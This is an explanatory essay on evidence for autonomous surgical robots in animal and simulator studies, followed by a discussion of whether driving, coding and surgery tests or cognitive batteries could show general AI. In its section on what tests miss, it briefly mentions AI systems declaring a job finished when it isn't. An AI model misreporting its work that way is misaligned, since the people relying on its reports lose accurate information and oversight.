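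*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a simulator for testing surgical AI and compares it with a real robot, using SRT-H on nine pig tissues and three of SRT-H's tasks. In some simulated failures, the scissors missed the duct, or the robot grabbed and cut the wrong tube. These failures may come partly from the simulator, so they don't establish how often the real robot would make these mistakes.

SRT-H also worked when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, although its training data included no such dye. This tested whether the models could still perform the task when colours changed, but not whether the robot could handle a bleeding vessel.

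### Hong Kong and Shanghai

The SRT-H experiment lacked the bleeding and breathing of a live animal. On 6 August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced that its researchers had completed the first tests on a live animal in which a surgical robot automated several different tasks (CUHK, 2025).

The robot held tissue out of the way, picked up gauze and clipped a vessel. It learned these tasks by trial and error in a simulator, and CUHK says it acts on visual input alone. Holding tissue and picking up gauze are jobs a surgeon might give to an assistant. Clipping is closer to the surgeon's own work, but testing it as a separate task doesn't show whether the robot can decide when and where to place a clip during an operation.

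The study appeared in *Science Robotics*, so other researchers can examine the methods. MedTech Spectrum reported that the team and Cornerstone Robotics, which made the robot, had completed the "world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery", but "clinical" normally refers to patients, and this was an animal test.

The evidence for Shanghai MicroPort MedBot's operation is weaker because it comes from a company statement. According to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*, the company's Toumai robot operated on a 30 kg pig on 24 December 2025, and an AI model called Neuron controlled key steps, including clamping the bile duct.

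Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) reports that the robot performed the surgery without any human assistance. But The Daily Tribune reports only that the robot completed key steps by itself, so humans may have done the others.

MedBot was more cautious than the headlines and, according to tech360.tv, warned against applying the result directly to human surgery. No country had approved the system for autonomous operations on people, and human trials had not begun. Even if the AI had performed the whole operation, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%.

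### Removing the appendix in live rabbits

The most informative work on live animals is a 2026 preprint from Seoul, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Yee, Oh and colleagues trained an AI to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms. They believe it is the first learned system to use electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with an electric current, in a living animal.

The system learned from demonstrations recorded without a robot. Sensors clipped to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments logged each movement during operations on four live rabbits, producing 849 usable demonstrations in 135 minutes. If the method works more widely, hospitals that don't own a surgical robot could contribute training data.

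The researchers then ran the system once on each of four other rabbits. In three of them, it grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought in the second instrument and cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments. The AI was in control for 15 to 34 seconds per animal. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the AI had directed any movement, and the team finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived a week of observation with no visible abnormality.

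Yee and colleagues attribute the failure in the fourth case to the robot's controller rather than the AI. This distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but the case still counts as a failure in a test of the whole system. With three successes in four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%.

Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position before handing over control, and pressed a key to tell the AI which phase the operation was in. The AI was supposed to work out the phase from the video, but its estimate agreed with the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time.

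The researchers' simulations suggest that much of the system's performance depended on the surgeon's knowledge of what to do next, which the surgeon supplied by pressing a key. When the simulator supplied the correct phase, the AI reached the point of closing its instrument on the tissue safely in 81% of runs. With a phase estimate based on video of the demonstrations, the figure fell to 25%. Each percentage comes from only 16 runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

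In the same simulations, Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of their system, partly by how closely each predicted the surgeon's recorded movements. As they retrained more of the part that processes images, these predictions became more accurate, but the share of runs with a dangerous strain at the point where the instrument enters the body rose from 6% to 69%. A benchmark that scored surgical AI on its agreement with recordings would have ranked the more dangerous versions higher.

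### Humanoid robots that surgeons controlled

In July 2026, *Nature* published a study in which humanoid robots took part in two complete gallbladder removals on live pigs. This was a larger part of the operation than SRT-H attempted, but surgeons controlled the humanoids throughout, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*.

In the first operation, one humanoid worked while a human surgeon assisted at the table. In the second, two humanoids worked side by side. Both operations succeeded, and Philenews' *Το ΑΙ μπήκε στο χειρουργείο* reports one complication, a small bleed that the team dealt with at once. The operations took much longer than they would have with existing surgical robots because the team had to recalibrate the humanoids several times.

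Humanoid robots could cost less and take up less space than specialised surgical systems. Each weighs 60 pounds and can hold ordinary surgical tools with an adapter, while a specialised system weighs about 1,800 pounds and often requires changes to the operating room. A surgeon could also use them to operate at a remote hospital, although the team is still working on the delay between the surgeon's movements and the robot's. Because a surgeon controls the robots, none of this is evidence about whether an AI can operate.

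The study shows that a cheap general-purpose robot has enough dexterity to remove a gallbladder when a surgeon controls it. A robot that can't do this operation alone may therefore lack judgement more than mechanical skill.

### Forecasts and continued supervision

In the 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform surgeons by 2053. Some technologists expect this much sooner, and SRT-H's perfect score seems to support them. The people building autonomous surgical systems describe a slower and more limited change.

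Asked whether his robots would work independently or under a surgeon, Krieger told Science Friday, "Always surgeon supervision." He said he wanted to help surgeons, not replace them, as patient numbers grow. A surgeon might watch the robot do parts of an operation and take over if something went wrong, which Krieger compared to parking and braking assistance in modern cars.

He was also cautious about timing. US regulators had recently approved a camera that follows an operation by itself, and he expected robots to take on suction and holding tissue over the next few years, but he thought autonomous procedures such as gallbladder removal would take considerably longer to reach hospitals. Michael Yip, a senior author of the humanoid study, sees potential in autonomous robots for places that lack surgeons, but one of his team's stated goals is an autonomous surgical *assistant*.

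Krieger expects robots to exceed surgeons in some respects. His group is working on tumour removal, in which a surgeon has to remember where a scan showed the tumour's edge because the tissue on either side may look the same. A robot that combined the scan with live video might cut more accurately than an expert. But it could do so under supervision and still be unable to handle an unexpected bleed. A forecast that robots will "surpass surgeons" therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the supervision.

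Hospitals had not moved far towards autonomous surgery by September 2026. Nordqvist (2026) wrote in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still controlled operations and that the next question was which individual tasks machines would take on first. HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* also described autonomous surgery as experimental, with the SRT-H study of July 2025 as its main example.

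In July 2025 Krieger said his team's next step was to repeat the SRT-H work in live pigs. If the system proved safe and effective in them, the team could design a first study in people and seek regulatory approval for it. A live-pig study would be much stronger evidence if the robot also did the dissection and the researchers included animals with unusual anatomy.

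## Whether passing all three tests would show general intelligence

A different kind of machine has attempted each of the three tests. Waymo's software drives, language models such as Claude write programs, and SRT-H clips and cuts the tubes leading to a gallbladder. If each improved enough to pass its own test, all three would be very useful, but their results would not be evidence that any of them could learn another job.

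### One system or three

*Levels of AGI* rates AI on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. A car that could drive itself anywhere would probably reach one of the top two performance levels, but under this scheme it would still count as narrow AI.

Marcus therefore insists that one system must do all the tasks on his list. A company could nominally meet this requirement by putting three programs behind one interface that sends each job to the right program. Inspection may not settle whether that counts as one system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules. It notes that developers often don't disclose how a system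 works inside, and that the human brain has specialised parts too.

A better check is to give the system a job its developers did not prepare it for and measure how much practice it needs. A person who learned to drive in 50 hours, about what many US states require of teenage learners, would cover 1,250 miles at an average of 25 mph. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles equal the distance covered by about 217,000 such learners. Mileage is not the same as training data, and Waymo also uses simulations and test drives. But even if its software had learned from only one in a thousand of those miles, it would have had as much practice as about 217 people.

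The comparison is unfair to the AI in one respect, because a 16-year-old learner has already spent some 93,000 waking hours finding out how people and objects behave. She knows, for example, that a child may follow a ball into the road. The AI should be allowed its general training too, so that only practice at the new job counts. A language model that learned to drive in 50 hours would then be strong evidence of generality.

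Learning from little practice does not by itself show general intelligence. SRT-H learned from about 20 hours of demonstrations, far less than a surgeon's training, but it learned only one part of one operation.

In people, success at one task is often good evidence of success at another. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, suggests checking whether this is also true of AI by giving it hidden tests of unrelated work, such as routine office jobs and video games, and seeing whether the scores rise together. He admits that a developer might happen to have trained its system on something similar. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubts that skill at a new game would reveal much about office work. The records in driving, coding and surgery can't show whether an AI's success at one task predicts its success at another, because they come from separate systems.

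### Is the body or the mind at fault?

Driving and surgery need sensors and moving parts, so a failure may have little to do with intelligence. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands can no longer operate, but she is no less intelligent. In the Seoul rabbit operations, the one failure came from the robot's controller, not the AI.

*Position* holds that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a battery of mental tests that also leaves out movement and touch, because the tests are meant to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators.

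One reply is that controlling a body is itself mental work. Hendrycks and colleagues base their battery on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, a standard list of abilities from that tradition includes touch, the sense of bodily movement, and physical coordination. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the body far more importance:

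generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensory and motor score

A system with perfect marks for every cognitive ability and zero for the sensory and motor domain would score only 0.5. That weighting may suit an employer who needs a versatile worker, but it seems wrong as a measure of intelligence, since a brilliant mathematician would lose much of her score if she became paralyzed.

Another reply is that a machine may need a body to learn how the world works. *Position* accepts that this could be true for some cognitive tasks. If it is, systems without bodies should also do badly on questions about the physical world. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions of this kind, such as which path a zip must follow to close a suitcase. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, which fits the theory, but the model may just have been poor at interpreting images.

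Testers can often rule out hardware as the cause of an AI's failure by letting a person control the same machine. Surgeons have removed pig gallbladders through humanoid robots, so if an AI failed at the same operation with the same robots, the robots' hands could not be the whole explanation. A person could similarly drive a robotaxi remotely, seeing only what its sensors detect. If the person passes and the AI fails, the AI lacks either judgement or coordination. Only someone who thinks coordination is not part of intelligence needs to find out which.

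### Few people could pass all three

Hardly anyone can drive, write large programs and also perform surgery. An AI that failed the surgery test could still match most adults, so whether the three tests are too strict depends on which people the AI is compared with.

*Position* requires a "Competent AGI" to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. No individual can do this, because nobody is at once an average professional translator, accountant and chemist. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare an AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Almost nobody in that sample could operate on a patient, so an AI that couldn't do so would be no worse than the sample in that respect. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly use the abilities of one well-educated person as their standard, not the combined skills of everyone.

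Requiring one system to have all three skills demands more breadth than most people have. But many people who can't perform surgery could have learned to if they had trained for it. In a fairer test, evaluators would choose one of the three jobs at random after developers had finished the system, then give the system the instruction and practice that a human trainee gets. A system that could learn any of the three jobs this way would match the human ability to learn new work, which no fixed list of skills captures.

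### What a pass or a failure would prove

A test is *sufficient* for AGI if only an AGI could pass it, and *necessary* if every AGI would have to pass it. The three tests are not sufficient, since three narrow systems could pass them.

Whether an AI must pass all three tests to count as generally intelligent depends on the definition. If the definition requires it to do 90 of 100 listed tasks, it could fail driving, coding and surgery, plus seven others, and still qualify. If it must do all the jobs that humans do, as in Nilsson's employment test, failing any of the three would rule it out.

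*Position* says that testers can show a system is not an AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Read strictly, this criterion excludes surgery and large-scale programming, which few people can do. Many people can drive, but driving is partly physical. So under the paper's rules, failing any of the three tests would not show that a system is not an AGI.

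The paper reaches a similar conclusion about Marcus's five tasks from 2022. Passing all of them may not show that a system is an AGI, although failing some may show that it is not. The paper proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks until the only failures they can find are too unusual to matter in practice. It does not list the tasks or set the share a system must pass, though it says that share would be very high and probably below 100%.

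The paper also recommends testing whether a system can learn new skills and recognise when to ask for help. Rewarding requests for help conflicts with testing unassisted work. A robotaxi that requests advice at the right moment shows good judgement about its limits, but the request counts against it when its driving is assessed.

### The battery in *A Definition of AGI*

The main alternative to work tests is to measure the mental abilities that work depends on. Hendrycks, Marcus and 31 others count a system as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these into ten broad abilities worth 10% each, then into narrower ones with sample tasks. A person tries the tasks on an AI, judges which abilities it has and adds up the marks, and a score of 100% means AGI.

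| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

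These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used the same 2025 figures. Newer models would probably score higher, but the table doesn't show by how much.

The zeros for long-term memory storage matter most. The tasks include recalling yesterday's conversation, or applying a new accounting format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that an average can hide a severe weakness. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

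This problem affects the running total more than the pass mark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system needs all ten abilities to pass, so it can't pass by doing well on a favourable selection, but that the battery doesn't require it to transfer those abilities to new conditions. A developer could therefore train separately for each ability, much as three companies could train separately for driving, coding and surgery.

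The marking is also subjective. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to produce different totals and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues say existing efforts lack robust comparisons with people. They propose giving hidden, independently checked tasks to AI systems and a large sample of people, then reporting the share of people each system outperforms on each of ten faculties. Many of the necessary tests did not exist in March 2026, especially for learning, attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build them in a blog post.

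### What each kind of test misses

A test battery can reveal weaknesses that don't show in a system's work. A coding agent with no lasting memory can still do a job by loading the whole codebase into its context window, the text it can consider at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail when a task depends on days or weeks of experience. A short programming test would miss the weakness. A year of maintaining software might expose it, but the battery would find it sooner and identify the cause.

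Work tests measure reliability much better than cognitive tests do. Two systems could both earn full marks for reasoning even if one makes a mistake every thousand steps and the other every million. That difference would hardly matter in a battery of short questions, but it could decide whether a large program works or a patient survives. Work also requires a system to combine abilities, often for hours, and exposes habits such as declaring a job finished when it isn't. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues say cognitive tests can help explain failures but can't replace trials of the actual work.

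### Why a capable system may stay off the market

Hospitals might not use an AI even if it could operate as safely as a surgeon. The law may have no procedure for licensing it, and a robot may cost more than the surgeon it replaces. Liability could also make it unprofitable. Suppose the AI injures the bile duct in 0.3% of operations, the same rate as surgeons, and its maker pays $500,000 (an invented figure) for each injury. The maker would need $1,500 per operation just to cover these claims. *Position* therefore defines AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

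A system's absence from the market is still some evidence that it is incapable, and the strength of that evidence depends on how long a capable system would probably take to reach the market. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a surgical AI can operate unaided, and assumes that an incapable one would certainly be unavailable. If a capable system had an 80% chance of still being unavailable after a year, absence at that point would lower the probability that the AI is capable only to 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8). If a capable system had just a 10% chance of still being unavailable after ten years, absence at that point would lower the probability to 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1).

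If driverless cars stayed off the market for a long time in places where they are legal, that would be fairly strong evidence of a technical or economic problem, because the market for driving is so large. A legal ban can also be a response to poor performance. California's freeway ban on Waymo, for example, followed mistakes by its cars. A system on the market may still rely on help from remote staff, so its release doesn't prove that it can work unaided. Supervised trials provide more direct evidence of ability, and regulators can allow them before general use.
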